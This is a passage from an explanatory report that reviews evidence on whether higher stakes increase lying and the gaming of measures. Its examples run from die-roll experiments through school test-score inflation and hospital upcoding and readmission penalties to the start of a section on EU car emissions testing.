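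The experimenters had told participants that reporting the wrong earnings was legal. This would have removed much of the fear of getting into trouble, even though the experimenters could see who lied. The design also raised the gain from lying by cutting the pay for honesty while keeping the pay for lying the same, so a lie never looked greedier as it became more tempting. Each participant faced all the payment levels, which may have drawn attention to the differences between levels.

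People also tend to lie more for larger rewards in *sender–receiver games*, where one participant tells another which of two options pays better and profits if the other believes a lie. The instructions ask the sender to choose between a true and a false message, so they too present lying as an ordinary move. But the lie also costs the other person money, so it is hard to tell whether senders who tell the truth do so out of honesty or concern for others.

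At the other extreme, *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) found less lying at the highest pay. In each of 20 rounds, 560 participants in Rennes opened boxes on a screen and reported the number in the first box they had opened. Depending on the number reported, the lowest pay level was 10 to 60 cents, the middle 1 to 6 euros and the highest 4 to 24 euros. Among participants who weren't told how many others in their group had reported honestly, an average of 32.5 percent lied per round at the lowest pay, 31.6 percent at the middle level and 20 percent at the highest. The pattern was much the same among those who were told after each round.

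The computer recorded what each person had seen, so Le Maux and colleagues could identify individual liars. The share of people who never lied was 36 percent at the lowest pay and 48 percent at the highest. The researchers had promised anonymity and no punishment for mistakes, and participants later said they hadn't worried about punishment. They may still have disliked the thought of someone seeing the lie. They may also have felt grateful for generous pay, or reluctant to cost the researchers so much. Le Maux and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

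Participants considered more than money when deciding whether to lie. At every pay level, people who had seen a 1 lied roughly 30 percentage points more often than people who had seen a 5. Yet changing a 1 to a 6 gained only 50 cents at the lowest level, while changing a 5 to a 6 gained 4 euros at the highest. A model in which each person lies once the gain exceeds a fixed amount doesn't explain this well.

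Le Maux and colleagues also cite two studies that help to reconcile these results. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2017) found that lying first rose and then fell as the stakes grew, which is how Carla and a group of people like her would behave. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) suggest that some people don't respond to the reward, some lie more as it grows, and some lie less. The average can therefore stay flat even when many people change their behavior. If a larger prize tempts 10 people in 100 to start lying and scares another 10 into stopping, the total stays the same.

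In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered a trial, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, with 1,250 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Two groups would play the die game for a real $1 or $10, two would play for hypothetical prizes of the same size, and a fifth would play only for the satisfaction of winning. The registry entry gives no results. With 250 people per group, the trial should reliably detect differences of about 12 points between groups. That is larger than any difference between prizes in the 2017 cheating game, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out a modest effect. The trial also can't test the drop at $50, because its largest prize is $10.

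### The trouble with averages

On the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue in *Meaningless Means #3* that averaging studies as different as these often produces a meaningless result. (This Uri is Uri Simonsohn, not Uri Gneezy.) They criticize a different meta-analysis, *The Truth About Lies* by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, which found that 52 percent of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30 percent in coin-flip tasks. One of the die-roll studies tested 12 Franciscan nuns. One coin-flip paper, which offered people a Lindt chocolate, was counted 48 times in the average, once for each combination of country and condition. Counting it once would have raised the coin-flip average to 35 percent. The averages therefore depend partly on which experiments researchers happened to run.

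Gerlach and colleagues replied that the gap between the two tasks remained after their corrections, but they agreed that controlled experiments are the best way to establish causation. The objection applies less strongly to the work of Abeler and colleagues. They also included the chocolate study, but because they analyzed individual people, its 1,440 participants made up only about 3 percent of the sample. Studies with larger prizes may still differ from the rest in other ways, which could distort their comparison between studies. Their comparison within studies is less vulnerable to this problem, and it points to slightly more lying at higher stakes.

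Older honesty research has also had problems with its data. In 2021 Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in a well-known field experiment on signing declarations of honesty, and the journal retracted the paper. That experiment didn't vary the size of a reward, so the retraction doesn't affect the results described here. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonesty. Such bias usually favors striking results, so it probably doesn't explain why so many studies report that stakes make no difference.

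### Does more money buy better work?

The share of a claimed score that comes from gaming also depends on how honest effort responds to money. In an older experiment that allowed both effort and lying, Mazar and colleagues (2008) paid people for each number puzzle they said they had solved, and compared these claims with the scores of a control group that couldn't cheat. According to Kajackaite and Gneezy, people inflated their scores somewhat when each puzzle paid 10 or 50 cents, but not when it paid $2.50 or $5. On that evidence, gaming's share fell as the pay rose. But participants who claimed many puzzles at $5 each may have expected closer scrutiny, as in the die game.

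Experiments that measure only honest performance give mixed results. Enke, Gneezy, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong because of faulty intuitions. Raising the stakes 100-fold made the students try harder, taking about 40 percent longer to answer, but their accuracy improved very little. In the banker model, this would be a low ceiling on real effort.

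Higher stakes did improve choices in a study of strategic games. According to King's College London's *Do higher stakes make for better decisions?* (2026), the economists Teresa Esteban-Casanelles and Duarte Gonçalves ran two games with more than 1,600 participants, varying separately how much each player and her opponent could win. Players with more to gain again took over 40 percent longer, but this time they also picked clearly inferior moves less often and predicted their opponents more accurately. Opponents who had more to gain were harder to predict.

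The same extra thinking improved play in these games but barely improved answers to the reasoning problems in Nairobi. One explanation is that extra thought helps when people already have a method that works and only need to apply it more carefully. If so, higher stakes will improve honest work in some jobs and not in others. Higher stakes may also make people better at gaming, because working out how to beat a scoring rule is a strategic problem too, but none of these experiments tested that.

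### From dice to organizations

Abeler and colleagues point to several studies in which people who cheat in these games also tend to cheat outside the laboratory. That supports using the games to compare people or settings, but it doesn't mean that the effect of a $50 prize predicts the effect of a $50,000 bonus.

The effect of exposure risk probably carries over best to the workplace. An employee who fakes one record among thousands is in a similar position to a player in the mind game, where larger rewards bring more lying, while an employee whose fake record would stand out is closer to a player in the cheating game. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that it might be better to make the incentive to cheat high where people worry more about exposure as the reward grows, and that it might make sense to keep it low where people have little such worry.

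The first half of that advice is risky, because the fear in the cheating game had no basis, as nobody checked the dice. Someone who plays once can't learn this, but an employee who fakes a record every week can. In the experiment of Le Maux and colleagues, lying became more common over the 20 rounds. Among participants who heard how others had behaved, it rose by 15 points between the first five rounds and the last five at the two lower pay levels. At the highest level it rose by only 4 points, which could be chance. Lying didn't increase with repetition across the studies with repeated reports that Abeler and colleagues pooled, so it isn't certain that people lose their fear this way, and 20 rounds in one sitting are very different from years in a job.

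Employees also see what their colleagues do. Among participants in Rennes who underestimated how many others were lying, those given no information lied 13 percent of the time, while those given the true figures lied 28 percent of the time. Among people who overestimated lying, the true figures lowered the rate from 48 to 40 percent, so the overall average barely changed. Cheating could therefore increase in a workplace where most people overestimate their colleagues' honesty and then learn the truth.

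People also usually give up more by being honest at work than in an experiment. A participant who truthfully reports a losing roll misses out on a prize, but a Wells Fargo banker who truthfully reported low sales had much more to lose, possibly month after month. An employer can also lose honest staff who keep missing targets that their colleagues meet by cheating, whereas an experimenter randomly assigns people to treatments and keeps them there.

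Finally, much gaming involves no lie, such as selling a customer a second account that she won't use. People who do this aren't held back by a reluctance to lie, and they have little to fear. The die games include no equivalent behavior. The closest experiment is by Gibson and colleagues, in which the false report was officially permitted and about one franc was enough to change what most people did.

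## Does more pressure on schools raise learning or only scores?

A rise in test scores can reflect both gaming and genuine improvement in skills such as reading and arithmetic. In the 1990s many American states began to reward or punish schools for test results, some harshly and others hardly at all. As the pressure grew, scores rose on the tests used to judge schools. Scores on other tests usually rose less, and sometimes not at all, but they seldom fell. Gaming also increased, but it is much less certain that it accounted for a larger share of the gains.

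Most of these studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, as their audit measure. It produces no results for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for it. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), a chapter in a handbook on educational measurement, describes NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes".

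### A gaming share for Texas

Education researchers use the term *score inflation* for the part of a rise in test scores that doesn't reflect greater learning. It can come from cheating or from drilling pupils on the kinds of question that appear every year.

Texas had ideal conditions for raising scores without raising learning. From 1994 the state tested pupils in seven grades with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards and used very similar ones the next year. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

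*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders' gains on TAAS with their gains on NAEP, using standard deviations, a unit of spread that makes different tests comparable. A gain of one standard deviation would take an average pupil past about a third of all pupils. For comparison, third graders in small classes in Tennessee outscored those in large classes by about 0.25 standard deviations in reading.

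Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. If the NAEP gain is the genuine improvement, the other 0.18, or 58 percent of the TAAS gain, came from gaming. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, while students of color gained 0.15 on NAEP. On the same assumption, gaming accounted for between 50 and 70 percent of their TAAS gain.

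These figures reflect everything that changed in those four years. White fourth graders nationwide improved by about 0.05 on NAEP. If those in Texas would have improved that much anyway, the state's own efforts added 0.26 on TAAS and 0.08 on NAEP, and the gaming share rises to 69 percent. Students of color in Texas improved no more on NAEP than those elsewhere, so by the same reasoning all of their extra gain on TAAS was gaming. This reasoning probably overstates gaming, because other states also had testing programs, which may have contributed to the national improvement.

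Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects to the whole comparison because pupils will naturally improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic test of the subject. The objection is fair, since the calculation counts as gaming anything pupils learned that NAEP didn't test. If NAEP detected only 70 percent of white pupils' real gain, their genuine improvement would be 0.19 and the gaming share would be 40 percent. Other errors understate gaming. For example, a school that makes its weakest third graders repeat the year raises the fourth-grade average on both tests, and the comparison counts the rise on NAEP as learning.

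Texas fourth graders' NAEP math scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, much faster than in the country as a whole. Their scores on TAAS, the state's own test, rose even faster, but those figures cover 1994 to 1998, so comparing the two gains can't reliably show how much of the TAAS increase came from gaming. In eighth-grade math, Texas improved only slightly more than the nation.

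Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Poorer pupils usually score lower on tests, but according to Education Next, that pattern didn't appear on TAAS in this sample. Teachers in low-performing schools reported more test preparation than teachers in other schools. That preparation could have hidden real differences between pupils, much as differences in gaming ability hide real differences in the muddled-information model. However, the 20 schools weren't representative of the state.

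### What Chicago's gains consisted of

A gap between scores on two tests doesn't show how teachers and pupils created it. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2002) uses much more detailed records from Chicago, the first large urban district to introduce high-stakes testing. From 1996–97, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Staff at schools that didn't improve could lose their jobs. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and math or go to summer school and retake the test. Roughly 20 percent of third graders repeated the year.

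Over the next four years, Chicago's scores on the Iowa test rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in math and 0.25 in reading relative to five other Midwestern cities. Chicago pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which the new policy didn't use. Scores on that test kept rising too, but after allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on them.

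Taken at face value, this puts the gaming share at about 100 percent. But the state test was a flawed audit measure, because it had been the higher-stakes test before the new policy. Newspapers compared schools' results on it, and from 1995 the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Teachers may have prepared pupils for the state test in those years and then switched to the Iowa test. If so, some of the earlier rise in state scores was gaming, and real learning could have replaced it after 1997 without causing a jump in those scores.

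Jacob compared successive year groups' answers to identical questions to find out which skills had improved. Between the mid-1990s and 1998, the proportion of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic math skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and problem-solving. The Iowa test puts more weight on computation than the state test does. Pupils who can now add fractions have learned something, and their scores are misleading only if taken as a sign of general mathematical ability.

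In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and only 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob suggests that they kept concentrating for longer. This is gaming by the definition used here, because trying harder on the day raises a pupil's score without making her a better reader. But it may also make the score more accurate, since a pupil who used to give up halfway through could probably read better than her old score indicated. Guessing could explain at most 10 to 15 percent of the gains.

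Schools also changed who took the test. Teachers placed more pupils in special education, where scores often didn't count. They also held back more pupils in grades without a promotion test, perhaps to give them an extra year before they had to take one. The share of pupils repeating fourth, fifth or seventh grade rose from just over 1 percent to more than 3 percent in 1997. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count under the policy, still rose, but math and reading scores rose two to four times as much.

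Chicago also provides some evidence on how the effects varied with pressure, because schools far above the probation line faced little risk of probation. The table groups schools by the share of pupils who had reached the national reading norm in 1995. The second column shows the extra rise in sixth graders' math scores on the Iowa test, compared with similar pupils in the safest schools. The third shows the change in math scores on the state test relative to their earlier trend, and the last shows the increase in special education placements among low-scoring sixth graders.

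| Pupils at the norm in 1995 | Extra gain, Iowa test | Change, state test | Increase in special education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% (most pressure) | 0.16 | −0.02 | 50% |
| 20–40% | 0.08 | −0.05 | 32% |
| Over 40% (least pressure) | 0 (baseline) | −0.14 | none |

The last column shows one form of gaming increasing with pressure. Some pupils may have needed the extra help, but that need is unlikely to have grown fastest in the schools closest to probation. The state test shows no matching decline in learning, as only the safest schools lost a statistically significant amount of ground on it. The two tests use different units, so subtracting one column from the other wouldn't give the share of gains due to gaming. But gains on the Iowa test did not carry over to the state test at any level of pressure, so there is no sign that this share rose with pressure.

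### Teachers who changed answers

Some of Chicago's teachers and administrators cheated outright. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for classrooms that combined unexpected swings in scores with suspicious patterns of answers. A teacher who alters many pupils' answer sheets tends to leave identical runs of answers, and the pupils' scores tend to drop the following year because they never learned the material. The two signs together are hard to explain without cheating, although a talented teacher could produce a sudden jump in scores and pupils who had the same lessons might make the same mistakes.

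By this method, serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, since careful cheating leaves fewer traces. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt checked the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms in the spring of 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms it had flagged. Classrooms that had improved a lot without suspicious answers kept their gains, as did randomly chosen classrooms. The retest shows that most large gains didn't come from altered answer sheets, but it can't distinguish broad learning from skill at that kind of test.

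Relatively minor changes in incentives strongly affected cheating, which increased substantially after the 1996–97 policy. But Jacob reports that this increase could explain only an extremely small part of the city's gains. If cheating spread to another 3 percent of classrooms and raised scores in each by one standard deviation, the city's average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with an actual gain of about 0.35 in math. Drilling and harder effort on test day could raise the average much more because many more people could take part.

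### Grading the pressure in each state

Two research teams rated states by how much pressure they put on schools and compared the ratings with results on NAEP. Loeb and Carnoy (2004), in *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?*, rated each of the 50 states from zero to five on its use of high-stakes tests to reward and sanction schools. From 1996 to 2000, eighth graders in states with high ratings gained significantly more in math on NAEP than those in states that did little or nothing. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, note that the link was particularly strong for Black and Hispanic pupils. The link also seems to have lasted, since *Turns out who knew strong state accountability systems might even be helpful*, a blog post from the advocacy group EdTrust, quotes a later report by Carnoy that found the same pattern in eighth-grade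 math from 1992 to 2003 and from 2003 to 2013.

In *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2006) built a pressure index for 25 states from the judgments of many reviewers. To track changes over time, they used a single expert's ratings, as the journal's editor, Sherman Dorn, explained in a note on the article. Nichols later wrote in *The failure of educational accountability to work as intended* that the team had found pressure to be significantly related to fourth-grade math, more weakly related to eighth-grade math, and unrelated to reading.

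The two teams agree more about the facts than about what to conclude from them. Both found that more pressure was associated with better math scores on a test that schools had little reason to game. Loeb and Carnoy examined only math, so they couldn't have noticed a lack of progress in reading. Nichols and colleagues examined both subjects, and it is easier to call a policy a failure if it raises scores in only one.

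The indexes also measure different things. A rating of a state's rewards and sanctions can miss how threatened teachers feel, while a reviewer's impression of pressure may depend partly on how loudly people complain. Each state counts as only one observation, so a few unusual states can change the result, especially in a sample of 25. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* used a third index, which combined details such as the difficulty of each state's proficiency standard and its allowance for statistical error. The results were inconsistent across grades and subjects. That study used NAEP scores from 2003 and 2005, after the federal No Child Left Behind Act had required every state to hold schools accountable, which probably made differences in pressure between states smaller.

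None of these studies compares NAEP with the states' own tests, so they can't show how the gaming share changes with pressure. They do bear on the more pessimistic claim that strong pressure reduces learning. If it did, NAEP scores should have risen less, or fallen, in the states with the harshest systems. Math scores rose more in those states, and there was no clear difference in reading.

However, the states chose how much pressure to apply, and those that chose a lot may have differed in other ways. The federal law allows a better comparison, because it imposed accountability on states that hadn't adopted it themselves. Dee and Jacob compared changes in those states with changes in states that already had similar systems. They found that the law raised fourth graders' NAEP math scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with some improvement in eighth-grade math and none in reading.

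States also set different standards under the law, so a school that was sure to pass in one state could be on the borderline in another. Columbia Business School describes a study that used these differences to estimate the effect of pressure. The pressure made teachers feel less secure in their jobs, and untenured teachers in the grades that counted worked longer hours than their peers. Pupils' gains on low-stakes exams in reading, math and science either improved or stayed the same. The longer hours suggest that some of the response to higher stakes was real work, though they don't prove that teaching improved.

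### Paying students and teachers in Mexico

In *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, Behrman, Parker and colleagues report an experiment that assigned incentives at random among 88 Mexican high schools with over 40,000 students. None of the American states or schools received their incentives at random. In one group of Mexican schools, students could earn money for their own results on math tests that followed the curriculum. In another, only teachers could earn it. In a third, students, teachers and administrators could all earn money, partly for individual results and partly for group results. The remaining schools offered no payments.

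Behrman and colleagues found the largest gains where everyone could earn money, smaller gains where only students could, and none where only teachers could. Martinelli, Parker, Pérez-Gea and Rodrigo (2018), in *Cheating and Incentives*, searched the answer sheets for signs that students had copied from each other. Copying was more common in the two groups where students could earn money than in the teachers-only group or the schools without payments. It also increased over the years in the groups with student payments.

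The incentives that raised scores also raised cheating, while the one that didn't raise scores led to no extra copying. The experiment can't show how the mix of learning and cheating changes with the size of the payment, because the groups differed mainly in who could earn money. Cheating also increased over the years, so a short trial might have underestimated it, since students needed time to learn how to cheat or to find out that they could get away with it.

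### The kind of threat

Most parents ultimately care about outcomes other than test scores. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes, Jennings and colleagues (2016) followed Texas high school pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. Texas gave each school a public rating that depended partly on its pass rates. The researchers compared pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating, schools with a chance of a higher one, and schools that could be fairly sure of keeping their rating.

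In schools at risk of the lowest rating, pupils scored higher in math, were more likely to complete a four-year college degree, and earned more at age 25. In schools with a chance of a higher rating, pupils gained nothing on average. The weakest pupils in those schools later did worse in college and earned less. Those schools had also classified more of them as eligible for special education, which exempted them from the test.

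One reason may be that exempting a failing pupil raises a high pass rate more than a low one. Suppose each of two schools has 100 pupils and is two passes short of its target. A school with 68 passes and a target of 70 percent can reach it by exempting three failing pupils, because 68 out of 97 is just over 70 percent. A school with 23 passes and a target of 25 percent must exempt eight, because 23 out of 92 is exactly 25 percent. Either school could instead teach two more pupils well enough to pass. The stronger school therefore has more reason to game, because gaming, in terms of the banker model, is easier for it.

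New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, show that gaming can be widespread even when teachers have little to gain. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff, 2019) found far too many scores just above the pass mark and far too few just below it. Teachers graded their own school's exams, and they had raised about 40 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short. The manipulation didn't depend on how much pressure the school was under or on whether teachers stood to gain. Many teachers apparently just wanted to help a pupil who had narrowly failed.

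Pupils still had a great deal at stake, since they needed to pass the exams to graduate. So the Regents case shows only that a school's own rewards and punishments may have little to do with the gaming there, not that stakes are irrelevant. The manipulation disappeared after the state changed how schools graded the exams. Easing the pressure on schools would probably have done nothing to reduce it.

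### How far the school evidence reaches

Of the three claims about rising stakes, this evidence best supports the one that gaming increases. The stakes in these studies range from no consequences to the risk that a teacher loses their job or a pupil has to repeat a grade. Within that range, stronger incentives for pupils or schools generally led to more copying, altered answers or exemptions. The teachers-only bonus in Mexico is an exception, and the Regents exams show that a lot of gaming can occur without pressure on the school.

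There is no proof that the gaming share rises as stakes increase. The Texas estimate of 40 to 70 percent for reading is large, but it comes from a single testing program at one level of stakes. We can roughly compare Chicago schools across several levels, but the comparison shows no clear trend.

The evidence that more pressure harms pupils is limited to particular groups, such as the weakest pupils in Texas schools that were pursuing a higher rating. State averages on NAEP don't show learning peaking and then declining within the range of pressure that American states have applied. Learning could still peak at higher stakes, such as a bonus worth several years of a teacher's salary, which no state in these studies offered.

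## How do hospitals, carmakers and executives respond as rewards grow?

Hospitals, carmakers and executives often know how much money depends on a measure, and researchers can sometimes observe how they respond when that amount changes. German hospitals recorded false birth weights when their payments depended on them. American hospitals facing fines for readmitting patients seem to have achieved about half of their reduction in readmissions through better care and half by admitting fewer of the patients who came back. As European governments tightened their rules on carbon emissions from new cars, a growing share of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. This is the clearest field evidence here that gaming can account for a larger share of improvement as stakes rise. Researchers disagree about whether higher stakes lead executives to misreport more.

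### Paying hospitals by diagnosis

Many countries pay hospitals a fixed sum per patient, based on the patient's category, or diagnosis-related group (DRG). This rewards efficient treatment, but also *upcoding*, which means recording a patient in a higher-paying category. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) distinguishes several kinds. A coder can list a real complication that colleagues used to leave out, which is legal and makes the record more accurate. Swapping the main and secondary diagnoses is semi-legal, and adding a complication that appears nowhere in the chart is illegal. A doctor or nurse can also falsify the chart itself, in which case an auditor who checks the code against the chart will find nothing wrong.

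Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a 1988 reform of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Many of Medicare's payment categories came in pairs. The higher-paid category in each pair covered patients who had complications or were over 69, and the other covered the rest. The reform dropped age from the definitions and recalculated prices, which widened the price gap much more in some pairs than in others. It caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions, so Dafny could compare how hospitals responded to large and small changes.

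Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. In an earlier version of the paper, Dafny estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or gave those patients more intensive or better care.

Upcoding therefore grew with the price gap, while care stayed much the same. If gaming made up nearly all of the response even to small price changes, its share could hardly rise with larger ones. But some of the recoding was probably accurate, because hospitals have little reason to look for complications when they earn nothing from recording them.

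### A few grams off a baby's weight

In 2003 Germany began replacing daily rates for newborn care with fixed payments that depend heavily on birth weight. The payment changes at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010 a hospital typically received about €27,200 for a surviving baby recorded at 1,490 grams and €13,800 for one recorded at 1,510 grams, although both would cost about the same to treat. Nobody can check the birth weight later, because babies lose around a tenth of it in their first few days.

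Jürges and Köberlein examined the records of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 grams. By comparing the recorded weights with a smooth distribution, they estimated that hospitals had shifted the weights of about 12,100 babies below a payment threshold between 2003 and 2010 and were overpaid €114 million for them. They found no such shift at several weights that didn't affect payment, such as 1,100 and 1,700 grams. The new system also didn't affect the recorded weights of stillborn babies, who need no neonatal care.

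For each threshold, the table shows how much more a hospital received in 2010 for a surviving baby just below it who had no major surgery, and how many babies hospitals moved below it over the whole period.

| Threshold (grams) | Extra payment, 2010 | Babies moved, 2003–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | €463 | 250 |
| 750 | €16,080 | 665 |
| 875 | €17,555 | 114 |
| 1,000 | €11,910 | 1,941 |
| 1,250 | €6,870 | 1,160 |
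| 1,500 | €13,357 | 3,908 |
| 2,000 | €9,768 | 3,051 |
| 2,500 | €2,972 | 1,044 |

The counts partly reflect how many babies are born near each weight, since far more weigh about 2,500 grams than about 750. But birth numbers can't explain why hospitals moved only 114 babies at 875 grams, where the reward was largest, but nearly six times as many at 750. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that 875 is hard to remember. Doctors already used 1,000 and 1,500 grams to define extremely low and very low birth weight, and staff responded strongly at both.

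To estimate the effect of the reward, the researchers compared the payment gap with the proportion of babies moved at each threshold in each year. Across the five thresholds from 1,000 grams upward, that proportion was 5.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher for each additional €1,000. But the thresholds differ in other ways, including how memorable they are. When the researchers looked only at changes over time at the same threshold, the increase shrank to 1.2 to 1.8 points and was barely statistically significant. It disappeared when they included all eight thresholds.

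Hospitals responded only weakly to the size of the reward at the 600-gram threshold. They moved an estimated 37 babies across it in 2007 and 39 in 2009, although the excess payment per baby fell from about €18,000 to less than €1,000 (the researchers' estimates of excess payments divided by their estimates of babies moved). Staff apparently learned that lower weights paid better and didn't track each year's prices.

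They may also have needed time to learn. From 2004, when the new system became compulsory, to 2010, the number of babies moved rose by 76 percent, from 1,145 to 2,012, while the average gain per baby rose by about half. Because the gain per baby and experience grew together, experience might explain part of even the modest effect of higher payments at the same threshold.

Upcoding differs more sharply between hospitals that can gain from it and those that can't. Hospitals without a specialized unit transfer very small babies elsewhere and earn nothing by recording lower weights. Births with a specialist in newborn care present had an upcoding rate about 25 percentage points higher than other births.

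Staff didn't lower the recorded weight of every baby they could. Babies recorded just above most thresholds had spent longer in the womb than their weight predicted, which suggests that staff had recorded the less mature ones below the threshold. At several thresholds, babies recorded just above and just below differed by about two to four days of pregnancy. Less mature babies stay longer and cost more, but once a hospital has admitted a baby, those costs give it no additional financial reason to falsify the weight. Jürges and Köberlein think staff found it easier to cheat when the payment would otherwise have seemed too low. People in the die experiments were also reluctant to lie, but here a good excuse seems to have helped staff overcome that reluctance. Staff also less often lowered the weights of babies who were likely to die almost at once, for whom the hospital received the same small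 payment at any weight.

Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that a recorded weight below a payment threshold apparently did not change the quantity or quality of care. As with the die, there was nothing to improve, because no hospital can honestly lower a baby's birth weight after the birth. Any change in recorded weight caused by the payment is therefore gaming, however large the payment is.

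### Readmission penalties

Hospitals have more room for real improvement when they are judged on how often patients return. Since 2012 Medicare has penalized hospitals with high rates of *readmission*, which means a patient is admitted to any hospital within 30 days of leaving one. The program began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Good treatment and careful discharge can prevent some readmissions, but a hospital can also lower its rate by not admitting patients who come back.

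Gupta (2020) shows in the online appendix how the size of the program's penalty varied. Medicare compares a hospital's readmission rate for each condition with the rate an average hospital would have with similar patients. A hospital whose pneumonia rate is 10 percent above that average can expect to lose a sum equal to roughly 10 percent of its yearly pneumonia revenue from Medicare. The loss doubles if the rate is 20 percent above average, and there is no loss if the rate is at or below average. A good record on heart attacks can't offset a bad one on pneumonia. The law caps the total penalty at 3 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments, but fewer than 5 percent of hospitals reached the cap in the third year.

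Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that had more reason to expect a readmissions penalty with hospitals that had less. He estimated that responses to the penalty accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period. He attributed about half of that effect to better care and the rest to hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

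Gupta separated genuine improvement from gaming by looking at patients who returned to an emergency department. A hospital's readmission rate rises if it readmits its own former patient, but not if it admits another hospital's. In a conference version, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), he reported that hospitals became much less likely to readmit their own former patients but no less likely to admit those of other hospitals. They seem to have put more of their own patients under "observation", a status that lets a hospital treat someone without admitting her. Medical reasons alone can't easily explain why a doctor would treat the two groups differently.

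Some patients who are refused readmission may do just as well under observation or at home. Keeping out a patient who didn't need a bed is a genuine improvement by the definition used here. However, in a working-paper version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta found suggestive evidence of harm to the affected patients. In that version, Gupta attributed 55 to 60 percent of the decrease in readmissions to better care, so the estimate of one-half depends somewhat on the analysis.

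The evidence for better care is also incomplete. Deaths after heart attacks fell, and hospitals appear to have treated these patients more intensively, using more supplies, imaging and procedures. For pneumonia, Gupta found less intensive treatment but closer adherence to recommended practice. For heart failure, adherence got worse and nothing else changed significantly. He concluded that any consistent improvements must be in things insurance claims don't record, such as better instructions when patients go home.

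Readmissions 31 to 60 days after discharge, which carried no penalty, barely changed. Gupta takes this as reassurance that no general trend explains the fall within 30 days. But if patients had left hospital in better health, some of the benefit might have lasted into the second month, though perhaps the improvements prevented only early problems, such as confusion about medicines.

Other economists doubt that the penalty did much. In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021), Ziedan and Kaestner argue that the methods in most earlier studies often can't reliably separate the program's effect from other causes. They used the kink in the penalty formula, where the penalty starts to rise from zero with each excess readmission. If hospitals respond to the penalty, their behavior should change at that point, but Ziedan and Kaestner found little effect.

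Their test has a weakness too. A hospital near the average can't know in advance which side of the line it will fall on, so it may respond much the same way on either side, which would make the kink in behavior hard to see. Still, if they are right, Gupta's estimate divides up an effect that hardly exists, and most of the fall in readmissions had some other cause.

Two other comparisons seem to bear directly on the size of the incentive. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that hospitals with larger incentives improved more. Part of this link was regression to the mean, because a hospital with an unusually high readmission rate in one period tends to have a lower one in the next even if it changes nothing. Adjusting for this made the link much weaker but did not eliminate it. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission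 Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such link using Medicare patients' share of a hospital's bed days as a proxy for the strength of the incentive.

Gupta's account of the penalty formula helps explain the second result. The penalty depends on excess readmissions and on revenue from the penalized conditions, so a hospital doesn't face a larger penalty just because it has many Medicare patients. The share of Medicare patients may therefore be a poor measure of the stakes. Neither comparison separates better care from selective admission at different penalty levels, so there is only one estimate of the gaming share, about half, and no evidence on whether it would rise with a larger penalty.

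### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory by running each model on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The test also measured fuel consumption, which directly determines emissions. At the start of the 2000s, carmakers had only a voluntary agreement to lower their average emissions. Later in the decade, France, the Netherlands and other countries tied car taxes to the test result. The Union then limited each maker's average to 130 grams per kilometer, counting 65 percent of its new cars in 2012 and all of them by 2015. A maker whose average exceeded the limit by 10 grams owed €710 per car.

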